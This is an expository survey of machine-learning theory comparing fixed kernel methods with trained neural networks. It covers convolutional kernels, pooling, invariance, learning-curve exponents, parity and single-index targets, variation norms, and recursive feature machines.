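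In the simulation, the five kernels' errors fell at roughly the predicted sample sizes when the target was the sum of xᵢxᵢ₊₁xᵢ₊₂ over all positions. Misiakiewicz and Mei then changed the sign of every second term, which makes the target depend strongly on position. This made no difference to the fully connected kernel or the local kernel without pooling. Both globally pooled kernels did no better than predicting zero, because they cannot represent functions that depend on position.

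Local pooling lies in between. It multiplies each function's eigenvalue by a weight that depends on how quickly the function's terms vary from one position to the next. With 30 pixels and pooling over five, the weight is 5 for functions that treat all positions alike and 0.2 for functions whose terms alternate in sign from one position to the next. The weights average 1, so local pooling makes some functions easier to learn and others harder, consistent with the conservation law.

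Even without pooling, the local kernel's eigenvalues differ among functions of the same degree. The eigenvalue of a product of pixels is proportional to the number of patches that contain all of them. With patches of five pixels, four patches contain a given pair of neighbours and only one contains a given pair four places apart, so the machine learns interactions between close neighbours first. Products of pixels too far apart to fit in a patch have an eigenvalue of zero, so the machine cannot learn them from any amount of data.

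### What invariance is worth without locality

In *Learning with invariances in random features and kernel models*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) studied invariance by itself, using filters as large as the image. Their theorem covers inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere or over vectors of ±1 entries, and targets that stay the same under a group of transformations. They proved that an invariant kernel needs fewer examples than one without the invariance by a factor of d^α, where d is the input dimension and α, which can be at most 1 in their result, measures how much the invariance reduces the number of polynomials of each degree. For shifts, α = 1, and for square images that may shift only sideways, α = 1/2.

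The saving can differ from the number of transformations. A smooth signal described by d frequencies can shift by any real distance, so the group of shifts is infinite, but the saving is only d.

Mei and colleagues examined two seemingly simpler ways to get invariance. One is to train an ordinary kernel machine and average its predictions over all shifted copies of each new input, which barely helps. With somewhat more than d^ℓ examples, an ordinary kernel machine learns the part of the target up to degree ℓ almost perfectly and none of the rest. The learned part is already invariant, so averaging doesn't change it, and averaging can't recover the higher-degree part.

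Data augmentation is another way to build in invariance to shifts. It adds every shifted copy of each training example to the training set. For kernel ridge regression, this gives exactly the same function as training the invariant kernel on the original data, but takes much more computation.

To test the prediction on real images, Mei and colleagues shifted each MNIST digit by a random amount, wrapping it around the edges, and compared a tangent kernel with its shift-invariant version. The invariant kernel reached the same error with far fewer examples. They also filtered the digits to keep only the strongest frequencies. As they kept more frequencies, the reduction in examples grew roughly in proportion at first and then levelled off, as expected if it depends on the effective dimension and not on the number of pixels.

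### Rough targets and the curse of dimensionality

Low-degree polynomials are very smooth. Rougher targets are usually hard to learn because of the curse of dimensionality, the rapid growth in the number of examples needed as the number of inputs grows. Invariance does not remove it. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) fixed the dimension and let the number of examples, n, grow. In their bound, an invariant kernel with n examples does as well as an ordinary kernel with up to |G| × n examples, where |G| is the number of transformations. This gain can be enormous, since d pixels have d! orderings, but the full gain appears only for very large n.

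Invariance does not change the exponent, though. If the target is only assumed to have a bounded slope, the error falls like n^(−2/(d+1)), so with d = 25 inputs, halving it takes about 8,000 times as much data. Bietti and colleagues showed that under their assumptions no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. They also extended the gains from invariance to targets that change little under small deformations, even when those deformations do not form a group.

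Local filters change the exponent with which a kernel machine's error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. Favero and colleagues trained kernel machines with filters of size s on random targets, each a sum of functions of t neighbouring inputs with smoothness exponent a. They found that, without a ridge penalty, the error falls like n^(−a/s) if s is at least t and the target is not too smooth for the kernel.

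The derivation takes a few lines.

1. For inputs spread evenly over a region with its edges joined, the modes of the kernel are waves on patches of s inputs, and slower waves have larger eigenvalues.
2. There are about k^s waves with frequency below k. With n examples the machine learns about n modes, so it learns waves up to a frequency of about n^(1/s).
3. The target's power beyond frequency k falls like k^(−a). Putting in k = n^(1/s) gives n^(−a/s).

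The exponent does not depend on the total number of inputs d. With a = 1, halving the error takes 2^s times as much data, which is 8 times as much for filters of size 3 and 512 times as much for a fully connected kernel on 9 inputs, where s equals d. In experiments by Favero and colleagues, with Laplace kernels on patches, the measured curves followed these predictions from a few hundred examples onwards. The error also fell faster with smaller filters on CIFAR-10.

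Step 2 relies on the approximate theory of learning curves, which treats eigenfunctions as Gaussian. Favero and colleagues proved a weaker exponent, still independent of d, for a ridge that shrinks slowly as n grows, but their proof assumes that their waves behave like Gaussian variables. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still concludes that the exponent depends only on the filter size.

In this analysis, a kernel with pooling has the same learning-curve exponent as one without. Pooling only divides the number of examples needed by the number of positions, since the machine no longer has to learn the same local function separately at each position. Favero and colleagues therefore credit locality for the success of convolutional architectures. That is right in the limit of large n, but at ordinary sample sizes a constant factor can be decisive. With 1,024 positions, a kernel with pooling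 would need 50,000 images to match the error of one without pooling trained on 51 million.

### What depth adds to a convolutional kernel

With a single layer of local filters, the kernel machine can represent only sums of functions of individual patches. Bietti (2021), in *Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models*, showed that if a second layer applies a quadratic kernel to the output of the first, the RKHS contains sums of functions that each depend on two patches. A cubic kernel extends this to three. Pooling after the first layer gives a smaller norm to functions that depend little on the exact distance between the two patches, and pooling after the second does the same for functions that depend little on where the pair lies in the image.

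On CIFAR-10, Bietti compared two-layer kernels with 3 by 3 patches that differed only in the second layer.

| Second layer | Patches that can interact | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 80.9% |
| Quadratic | 2 | 86.9% |
| Cubic | 3 | 87.7% |
| Exponential | any number | 87.9% |

Most of the benefit of depth comes from letting pairs of patches interact. Larger patches in the second layer raised accuracy to 88.3%, about the same as that of a well-known ten-layer convolutional kernel. Depth therefore helps a convolutional kernel in a way that it can't help a fully connected one, because a single fully connected hidden layer already combines all the pixels.

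Without pooling, a two-layer kernel that skipped positions instead of averaging over them got less than 40% right with 10,000 training images, while comparable kernels with pooling got about 80%. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix without pooling also fell much more slowly, so that kernel spread its learnability over many more functions.

Bietti's error bounds also suggest that a well-chosen architecture reduces error. When the target is the sum of one function over all pairs of patches, the bound with the best pooling and patch size is smaller than the bound with no pooling and the largest patches by a factor of |Ω|^2.5, where |Ω| is the number of positions. This factor is about 34 million at 1,024 positions. The calculation assumes that patches at different positions are unrelated, which is untrue of photographs, and it compares upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by much less.

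### Exact kernels on real images

Computing a pooled convolutional kernel requires tracking, for every pair of images, how each position in one relates to each position in the other. For 32 by 32 pixel images, this means about a million numbers per layer for each pair. Researchers had thought this infeasible for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 and had estimated the kernels by random sampling. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient exact algorithm for convolutional tangent kernels and ran it on graphics processors.

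| Layers | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 64.5% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 65.9% | 64.1% |
| Global pooling | 70.5% | 75.9% | 76.7% | 77.4% | 77.1% |

The best accuracy, 77.4%, was about ten points above the previous record for a fixed kernel on CIFAR-10 and five to six points below that of finite networks with the same design. Pooling raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points. Adding layers improved the pooled kernels up to a point but barely changed the others. With only 2,000 training images, the pooled kernels were still eight to nine points ahead of the unpooled ones.

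Four years later, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, spread the computation over many machines and reached five million training images. The kernel matrix took up about 100 terabytes. A better architecture can reduce error but require far more computation. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel matrix takes less than a minute to compute on one graphics processor and gives an error of around 40%. The kernel of the Myrtle network, a ten-layer convolutional design with pooling between the layers, takes about 300 hours and gives an error of around 10%.

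Adlam and colleagues trained a fully connected kernel, a convolutional kernel without pooling, and the Myrtle kernel on growing subsets of CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images. Beyond the smallest subsets, the squared error fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude. The exponent was smallest for the fully connected kernel and largest for the Myrtle kernel, so the advantage of the better architecture keeps growing with more data. The exponents were lower when the test images came from the original CIFAR-10, and lower still on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

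The convolutional kernels improved faster than the fully connected one, which fits the theory of Favero and colleagues. In that theory pooling should not change the exponent, so the Myrtle kernel's lead over the convolutional kernel without pooling does not fit if pooling caused it. But the two kernels also differ in depth, and the Myrtle kernel pools between layers, which affects how patches interact. The theory covers only one layer, so this comparison cannot settle whether it is right about pooling.

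A poor architecture is hard to make up for with data. After training on two million synthetic images, the fully connected kernel classified 69.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Arora and colleagues' pooled kernel had done better with 50,000 real images.

The same holds for data augmentation. Adlam and colleagues expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold, to a million images, by flipping and cropping the originals and changing properties such as brightness and contrast.

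| Kernel | CIFAR-10 test set | CIFAR-10.1 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 49.1% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 81.3% | 66.3% |
| Tuned Myrtle | 91.2% | 79.4% |

The 91.2% accuracy was the highest published for a pure kernel method at the time. A finite Myrtle network with augmentation had reached 96.0%. The theorem of Mei and colleagues suggests why augmentation helped the fully connected kernel so little. Adding shifted copies of the images can at best make a kernel invariant to shifts of the whole image, which in the counting example still leaves 175,275 cubic functions. It does not restrict the kernel to functions of neighbouring pixels.

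The work for a pooled kernel grows with the square of the number of pixels. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, each kernel value would take 2,401 times as much work as at 32 by 32. Adlam and colleagues went up to 64 by 64, with 100,000 photographs from 200 classes. The Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% accuracy, compared with 43.1% and 45.4% for two finite networks that others had trained without augmentation.

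Architectures for other kinds of data also have kernels, including graph networks and networks with self-attention layers, the main component of language models. Adlam and colleagues tested two kinds of kernel outside vision. A kernel from a one-dimensional convolutional network predicted how mutations affect a virus protein, and it beat the best published result on three of six versions of the task. A graph kernel predicted the biological activity of small molecules with an average precision of 0.265. Comparable finite graph networks had scored 0.202 and 0.227, and the best system 0.301.

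### The cost of a mismatch

An architecture helps only if its restrictions suit the target, and with fixed features the designer must choose those restrictions before training. In experiments by Favero and colleagues, a kernel with filters smaller than the target's patches reached an error that more data did not reduce. Aerni and colleagues showed that filters that are too small also make fitting noise more harmful.

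A kernel whose filters are too large needs more data. Suppose the target is a sum of functions, each of three neighbouring inputs, and the kernel has filters of size five. The exponent of the learning curve is then a/5, whereas filters of size three would give a/3. With a = 1, halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of 8. The kernel has to allow for every function of five neighbouring inputs, and because its eigenvalues are fixed, it cannot adapt when the training examples show that two of the five are irrelevant.

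## What can a trained network learn that a fixed kernel cannot?

A network's features can change during training, whereas a kernel's eigenvalues are fixed. This helps most when the label depends on very little of the input. The simplest case is a single-index target, f(x) = g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector and g is a function of one variable. A multi-index target depends on the input along a few unknown directions.

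Suppose the target depends on the input x only through u·x, where u is a fixed direction. If you knew u, you could project every input onto it and fit a curve through a few dozen points. A rotation-invariant kernel gives a function of u·x the same norm as the same function of any other direction, so its learnability is spread over all of them, which in 100 dimensions means about 170,000 linearly independent cubic functions. In a fully connected network, each hidden unit's output depends on w·x, where w is its vector of incoming weights. Gradient descent can turn w towards u, and once every unit's w points along u, only a function of one variable remains to be fitted.

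### Three bits out of a hundred

The difference is easy to calculate for parities. Suppose each input is a random string of 100 signs, +1 or −1, and the label is a parity, the product of the signs at three unknown positions. There are 161,700 ways to choose the positions, and each gives a different parity. Any two of these parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are orthogonal functions.

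A dot-product kernel depends only on the inner product of its two inputs. Reordering the positions of both strings in the same way leaves its value unchanged, so all 161,700 parities have the same learnability. By the conservation law, their learnabilities add up to at most the number of training examples, so with 10,000 examples each is at most 0.062. Simon and colleagues showed that the error is at least (1 − learnability)², so here it is at least 0.88 of the label's variance, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere.

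The examples contain far more information than the kernel machine uses. Each example rules out about half of the wrong triples. After 18 examples, fewer than one wrong triple remains on average, and after 28 the chance that any remains is below one in a thousand. A computer can test all 161,700 triples in a fraction of a second.

The argument holds for any kernel chosen in advance, not only rotation-invariant ones. The learnabilities of the 161,700 parities still add up to at most 10,000, so the kernel learns the average parity just as badly. A designer who already knew the triple could pick a kernel whose only feature is the product of those three signs, and would then need only one example. The kernel machine fails because someone has to choose the kernel before knowing the triple.

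### How a gradient step finds the direction

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, worked out what the first step of training does to a two-layer ReLU network. The inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1, and the target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on r hidden directions out of d. The network's output starts at zero, so the gradient for a unit's incoming weights is proportional to the average of yx over the examples that activate the unit.

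That average can be written as a series in w, the unit's starting weights. After the constant and linear parts of the labels have been subtracted, its leading term is Hw/√(2π), where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. For a single-index target, H equals the average of g″ times the matrix uuᵀ, so

Hw = (average of g″) × (u·w) × u.

Since u·w is a scalar, the update is parallel to u for any w. Units differ only in how far they move and whether they move in the direction of u or −u.

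The signal is weak, so detecting it takes many examples. A random w of length 1 has an inner product with u of about 1/√d, so the signal is about that size. An average of n random vectors in d dimensions has a random error of length about √(d/n), which is smaller than the signal once n exceeds d².

Damian and colleagues then used a large first step, with weight decay tuned to cancel the starting weights and leave only the update. They froze the first layer, drew new random offsets and fitted the output layer with a ridge penalty. The network is then a kernel machine whose features depend only on the r hidden directions. It learns the target from about d²r + dr^p examples, whereas a fixed kernel needs about d^p. With d = 100, r = 1 and a target of degree p = 4, and ignoring constants, the network needs roughly 10,000 examples and the fixed kernel 100 million.

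In a small experiment, the inputs had ten coordinates and the target depended only on the first, with half its variance in a quadratic term and half in a quartic term. The tangent kernel and a network with frozen random features both learned the quadratic half and stayed at an error of 0.5. The network with one trained step went from an error of 1 to nearly 0 without stopping at 0.5. Once the network has found the relevant direction from the quadratic term, the quartic term is easy to learn.

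The learned direction is also reusable. Damian and colleagues trained a network on one target, then retrained only its output layer on a cubic function of the same hidden direction. When the first task had at least about d² examples, a handful of examples of the second were enough to beat the trivial prediction. Without useful pretraining, the second task needed about d³ examples.

One gradient step can help with fewer than d² examples if the target has a linear part. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of hidden units grow in proportion. There are then far more quadratic functions than examples, and no rotation-invariant kernel in a broad class can beat the best linear function of the input. The first gradient step changes the weight matrix almost entirely along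 one direction, which is roughly the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels and overlaps with u.

The gain then depends on the size of the step. With a step of moderate size, the new features always improve on the random ones, but ridge regression on them still cannot beat the best linear function, and the improvement vanishes as the width goes to infinity. With a step larger by a factor of √width, as in the maximal update parametrisation, ridge regression on the new features can sometimes beat the best linear function. When the activation and the target are both the error function, a smooth curve rising from −1 to 1, the error is at most of order d/n. Ba and colleagues proved such gains only for particular pairs of activation and target, and they fitted the output layer on fresh data. They expect that most targets, even single-index ones, need more than one step.

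### What gradient descent struggles to find

The first gradient step works because some simple part of the target reveals the direction. If g(z) = z³ − 3z, the average of g″ is zero, so H and the leading term of the gradient vanish.

The information exponent s measures how hard it is to find the target's direction. It is the lowest degree above zero in the Hermite expansion of g, which is 1 for a ReLU and 3 for z³ − 3z. According to *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025), training a network usually takes about d^s or d^(s/2) examples, depending on the method, while a kernel needs d^p for a polynomial of degree p. The network's advantage is therefore greatest when s is small and p is large, and it can be slight when s and p are equal.

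It is also hard to find which inputs a three-bit parity depends on. If the label is y = x₁x₂x₃, then yx₁ = x₂x₃, so the gradient for the first weight is proportional to the average of x₂x₃ over all examples, counting those on which the unit is inactive as zero. Suppose the unit starts with weights of ±1 and becomes active when its input is one standard deviation above the mean. With d = 100, the average has a magnitude of about 0.0024, and the corresponding average for each of the 97 irrelevant weights is almost zero. With 10,000 examples, each estimate has a random error of about 0.004, so the three relevant weights don't stand out.

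Making the signal four times the random error takes about 430,000 examples, which is more than a dot-product kernel needs to learn the parity. In higher dimensions the kernel needs more, because its requirement grows like d³ while the requirement for this step grows like d². At d = 1,000, the step needs about 43 million examples and the kernel about 150 million. A real network has many units and takes many steps, which can lower the number it needs. Still, these separations concern growth rates and may not show at a given size.

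Learning parities by gradient descent also takes a minimum amount of computation. With squared loss, the labels affect the gradient for each weight only through averages of y × h(x), where the function h depends on the weight. An estimate of such a correlation from n examples has a random error of about 1/√n. Parities are orthogonal, so the squares of their correlations with h add up to at most the average of h². If that average is 1, at most n parities can have a correlation with h above 1/√n. One correlation measured on 10,000 examples can therefore rule out at most 10,000 parities.

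| Signs in the parity (of 100) | Possible parities | Examples an exhaustive search needs | Examples for a dot-product kernel to reach learnability 0.5 | Correlations needed, with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | 18 | 80,850 | 17 |
| 5 | 75 million | 27 | 38 million | 7,500 |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 44 | 8.7 trillion | 1.7 billion |
| 20 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 69 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

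The last two columns give lower limits. A network with a million weights computes a million correlations per step. By this count, a ten-sign parity takes at least 1,700 steps, which is feasible, and a twenty-sign parity takes more than 50 billion steps, although 69 examples are enough to identify it in principle.

Damian and colleagues used the same kind of argument for Gaussian inputs. They constructed degree-p polynomials in one hidden direction that no learner of this type should find with fewer than about d^(p/2) examples. They call the step from correlations to examples a heuristic, because the theorem allows worst-case errors in the correlations, whereas sampling errors are random.

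Other algorithms avoid this limit. A parity is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so with noise-free labels Gaussian elimination finds it from little more than 100 examples, however many signs it involves. For Gaussian inputs, squaring the labels helps. When y = z³ − 3z, y is uncorrelated with every quadratic function of the input, but y² is correlated with some of them, which reveals the direction.

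According to *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026), about d examples are enough to learn a single-index target efficiently for generic g. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) adds that for polynomial g, efficient algorithms need no more data than algorithms with unlimited computation, apart from logarithmic factors. It describes it as an open question whether gradient training of a network can match the best known limit for some harder, non-polynomial targets.

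### Why a kernel norm makes one direction expensive

Networks and kernels can also be distinguished by how they penalise weights. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, considered networks with one hidden layer that contains every possible hidden unit. Such a network computes an average of all the units' outputs, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. Penalising the average squared weight gives an RKHS norm, and learning is then kernel regression. Penalising the average absolute weight gives the variation norm, which does not correspond to any kernel.

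The two norms hardly differ when the weight is spread evenly over the units, but they differ enormously when it is concentrated on a small fraction of them. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10¹⁶ lies within 45 degrees of a given u. If the units within that cone have equal weights and all other units have zero weight, an average absolute weight of 1 requires each weight in the cone to exceed 10¹⁶ in size. The average squared weight is then also above 10¹⁶. A single unit has a variation norm of at most 1 but generally lies outside the RKHS.

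Weight decay leads to the variation norm in ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change the function. Among these equivalent scalings, the one with the smallest sum of squares has a penalty proportional to the norm of the incoming weights times the absolute value of the outgoing weight. Adding this up over all units gives the variation norm, up to a constant.

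Bach derived upper bounds on the error of a learner that limits the variation norm. For a ReLU network and a target with bounded slope, the bound falls like n^(−1/(d+3)) with no further assumption, and like n^(−1/(s+3)) if the target depends on only s unknown directions, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 20 and s = 1, halving the bound takes about 8 million times as much data in the first case and 16 times in the second. The faster rate doesn't require specifying in advance that such directions exist. If the learner limits the kernel norm instead, the bound stays at the slow rate even when the target depends on one direction, and Bach gives examples of such targets that have around d/2 derivatives but are still too rough for the RKHS.

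However, nobody knows how to compute Bach's learner efficiently. One natural method adds one unit at a time, but finding the best unit to add is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Bach left open whether any fast method reaches the same rates. The gradient-step results cover narrower families of targets, but they come with an algorithm that runs in reasonable time.

### A separation that holds for every input distribution

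All the results on gradient training above assume a particular input distribution. An advantage that depends on Gaussian or uniformly random inputs might disappear on other data. Feldman and colleagues asked in 2026 whether an advantage could hold for every distribution, and Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, answered that it can.

In Barzilai's problem, the input has m blocks of m² bits each. Each block has an unknown set of required bit values, such as "bit 4 is 1 and bit 9 is 0", and the label is positive if at least one block has all its required values. The learner is a two-layer ReLU network with a separate group of units for each block. Training updates the hidden layer once, using only the sign of each gradient, and then runs stochastic gradient descent on the output layer.

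The first step turns some units into counters. Random noise added to the units' offsets leaves a few units each active on only a handful of positive examples. For each of these units, the sign step raises the weight on every condition that at least one of those examples meets, and leaves the other weights near zero. The unit's input then falls by 1 for each condition that a new input meets but none of those examples did. If those examples all met the block's checklist, the conditions counted include every violation of it. The output layer combines many such counters into an accurate classifier.

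Training takes time exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, whatever the input distribution. Barzilai compares this with the number of fixed features a linear classifier would need to represent every function in the problem. That number is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0, so it exceeds any fixed power of the training time once m is large enough.

The result settles the question in principle, but the setting favours the network, whose connections already match the division into blocks. The network's training time also grows faster than any power of m. The lower limit is on the number of features, so it doesn't directly bound the amount of data that a Gaussian kernel, which has infinitely many features, would need.

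### When learned features hurt

A network gains nothing by rotating its weights if the target depends equally on all input directions. Damian and colleagues note that the polynomials of degree p in d variables form a space of dimension about d^p, so every method needs about d^p examples to learn an arbitrary one.

In such cases, learned features can do worse than fixed ones. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, used random targets on a sphere in d dimensions that vary in the same way in every direction. A number ν sets their smoothness: the typical squared difference between the target's values at two nearby points shrinks like the distance to the power 2ν, for small ν. One learner was the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. The other was an infinitely wide network of the same kind, with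 the smallest variation norm that fits the data. The squared error falls like n^(−β), where

tangent kernel: β = min(2d, 2ν)/(d − 1)

learned features: β = min(d + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1).

For rough targets, the kernel's error and the network's error fall at the same rate as the amount of data grows. For smooth targets in more than two dimensions, the kernel's error falls faster. With a very smooth target in ten dimensions, ten times as much data divides the kernel's error by about 170 and the network's by about 22.

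The network does worse because its representation is sparse. The solution with the smallest variation norm uses at most n hidden units. Each ReLU unit has a crease across the whole sphere, along the boundary between the inputs that activate it and those that don't, so a sum of n units approximates a smooth function poorly. A tangent-kernel function centred on a training point averages over units in all directions, so it is rough only at that point and the point opposite. Petrini and colleagues obtained the same sparsity without a penalty by starting from small weights.

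The derivation uses non-rigorous arguments, checked with simulations. The two exponents differ only if ν exceeds (d + 2)/2, so in high dimensions the target must be extremely smooth for the kernel to do better.

Petrini and colleagues think that image classification has this kind of smoothness in certain directions, because slightly stretching or bending a photograph rarely changes what it shows. On several standard image datasets, fully connected networks that learned features had higher test errors than the tangent kernel. In the 2020 comparison by Lee and colleagues, much of the kernel's advantage came from avoiding the random variation between networks. Petrini and colleagues removed that variation by averaging over many random starts, and the kernel still had lower error. They also found that small deformations of the image changed the feature-learning networks' predictions more than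 the kernel's. They call this a plausible cause of the networks' worse performance, but the evidence is a correlation.

### From synthetic targets to images

The theorems on hidden directions therefore seem to predict, wrongly, that fully connected networks outperform fixed kernels on images. This is partly because most of the theorems assume that inputs vary equally in all directions, whereas photographs vary mostly along a few smooth patterns.

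Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, worked out how this affects a kernel machine. In their model, the target depends on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs have r² times as much variance along those directions as along the rest. A rotation-invariant kernel then learns polynomials of degree ℓ from about D^ℓ examples, where

D = max(d₀, d/r²)

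is the effective dimension.

With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, a kernel machine needs about a million examples to learn quadratic functions if all directions have equal variance. If the relevant directions have 64 times as much variance as the others, D falls to 16 and about 256 examples are enough. The kernel machine then does as well as if the relevant directions were known in advance. For networks, Ghorbani and colleagues proved that the number of hidden units needed to approximate the target depends on d₀ and not on r, but they did not prove that training finds such a network. In their simulations, trained networks did better than the kernel machine. The networks' performance also fell as the variances became more equal, though by less than the kernel machine's, and the theorem does not explain this drop.

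The model can be tested on real images by making the relevant directions less prominent and comparing how much accuracy each learner loses. Ghorbani and colleagues did this by adding noise to the fine detail of clothing photographs, in both the training and the test images, which evens out the variances across directions. On the original photographs, a two-layer network, its kernels and a quadratic polynomial all had similar accuracy. As the noise grew, every method got worse, but the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's.

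They also tried the opposite change, replacing the coarse patterns in each image with random noise of the same mean and covariance. The label then depended on fine detail, which accounts for little of the variance. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the tangent kernel of a small convolutional network again lost accuracy much faster than the network. These experiments are the best evidence that the theory applies to real data, because they vary the one property that matters in the theory. They also imply that kernels do well on ordinary photographs largely because the useful directions happen to have the most variance.

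The theory fits less well for convolutional networks on unaltered images, where the networks do beat their kernels. In the theory, when there is a single hidden direction, the error stays high until there are enough examples to find it, then drops sharply. Vyas and colleagues instead measured errors that fell smoothly as a power of the number of examples, and faster for the network than for its kernel. A task with many hidden features, some much easier to find than others, might produce a smooth curve. But none of these theorems predicts the two rates, and most describe fully connected networks trained one layer at a time.

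Fixed features do not always do better on images. When Lee and colleagues added flipped and cropped copies of the images to the training set, a tuned fully connected network beat the best kernel. The extra copies may supply the smoothness under small image changes that a sparse representation lacks. That would reconcile this result with the findings of Petrini and colleagues, but neither group tested this explanation.

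The transfer result of Damian and colleagues is closer to practice, where engineers often take a network trained on a large dataset and retrain only its last layer on a small new one. The theorem gives conditions under which this works, and the number of new examples it requires depends on the number of hidden directions, not on the size of the input.

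## Can a kernel machine learn its own features?

A kernel machine misses hidden directions because its designer chooses the kernel before seeing any labels. You can instead fit a kernel machine, use the fitted function to improve the kernel, and then fit the machine again.

### Tuning a kernel to the labels

Practitioners have long adapted kernels by tuning the width on held-out data. Kernel alignment, an idea from the early 2000s, instead scores a kernel directly against the labels. With labels of ±1, the score is

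(total of yᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs) / (n × ‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the kernel matrix. The score is 1 if K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = yᵢyⱼ for every pair, and 1/√n if each input resembles only itself. A designer adjusts the widths, or the proportions in a mixture of several kernels, to raise the score, and then trains a kernel machine as usual.

This works when the kernel has few adjustable parameters. A kernel flexible enough to equal yᵢyⱼ on every pair of training points scores 1 even if the labels are random. Stretching or shrinking a 100-dimensional input along any set of directions takes a symmetric matrix with 5,050 free entries, too many to choose by trial and error.

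### The recursive feature machine

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin found a way to fill in that matrix without a search. Their recursive feature machine (RFM), which they published in *Science* in 2024, uses a kernel that measures distance through a matrix M:

K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′) / 2σ²).

This is the Gaussian version, but other kernels work too. M starts as the identity matrix, so the kernel is initially an ordinary Gaussian. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

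1. Fit a kernel machine f to the training data with the current M.
2. At each training input, compute the gradient of f with respect to the input. This vector lists how fast the prediction changes as each coordinate changes.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix, and average these matrices over the training inputs. The result is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its j-th diagonal entry is the average squared slope of f along coordinate j.
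4. Replace M with a power of the AGOP, usually its square root, and return to step 1.

Ten rounds or fewer are usually enough, and practitioners keep the round that does best on held-out data.

A two-coordinate example is small enough to work through by hand. The training inputs are the four corners (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the label is the first coordinate, so the second is irrelevant. The kernel is Gaussian with width 2, and there is no ridge. After the first fit, the function's slope along the first coordinate is 0.771 at every corner. Its slope along the second is 0.189 at two corners and −0.189 at the other two, so the off-diagonal entries of the AGOP average to zero. The new M is the square root of the AGOP, so its diagonal entries are 0.771 and 0.189. The table also gives the prediction at the new input (1, 3), where the right answer is 1.

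| Fit | Weight on coordinate 1 | Weight on coordinate 2 | Prediction at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Second | 0.771 | 0.189 | 0.84 |
| Third | 0.820 | 0.045 | 0.96 |
| Fourth | 0.809 | 0.011 | 0.99 |

The first fit is poor at (1, 3) because a Gaussian kernel machine's predictions return to zero away from its data in every direction. But the first fit already varies less along the irrelevant coordinate, and each round increases the difference. The weight on the first coordinate settles at 0.811, while the weight on the irrelevant one falls about fourfold per round.

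The conservation law for learnability assumes a kernel chosen without using the labels, so it doesn't limit an RFM. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) tested RFMs on parities of two, three or four signs out of 50. They used 50,000 examples for four signs. By the conservation law, a fixed Gaussian kernel trained on that many examples has an error of at least 61% of the label's variance. The RFM learned the task within five rounds, and its matrix was concentrated on the relevant signs.

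### Do trained networks contain the same matrix?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues designed the algorithm to imitate a pattern they had measured in neural networks. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. The squared length of Wh is hᵀWᵀWh, so WᵀW determines which input directions the layer amplifies. Their claim, the neural feature ansatz, is that in a trained network WᵀW is proportional to a power of the AGOP computed with respect to that layer's input. Experiments on fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers supported the claim, but it had no derivation.

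A short calculation gives the exponent for a network without activation functions. The network's output is a matrix times x, so its gradient is that matrix at every input. A direction that the whole network stretches by a factor s therefore has an eigenvalue of s² in the AGOP. Weight decay makes the L layers share the stretching equally, so the first layer stretches by s^(1/L), and the matching eigenvalue of WᵀW is s^(2/L). WᵀW is therefore the AGOP to the power 1/L. With two layers this is the square root, the usual choice in an RFM, but the right exponent depends on depth.

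Boix-Adsera and colleagues looked for a relation that has to hold. Suppose training with weight decay of strength λ has converged, so that the gradient of the total loss with respect to W is zero:

λW + average over examples of (loss gradient at the layer's output) × hᵀ = 0.

Multiply on the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀ turns the loss gradient at the layer's output into the loss gradient at its input, so

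WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (loss gradient at the layer's input) × hᵀ.

The features at convergence theorem (FACT) has no exponent to tune. In five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it generally matched the weights more closely than the neural feature ansatz did.

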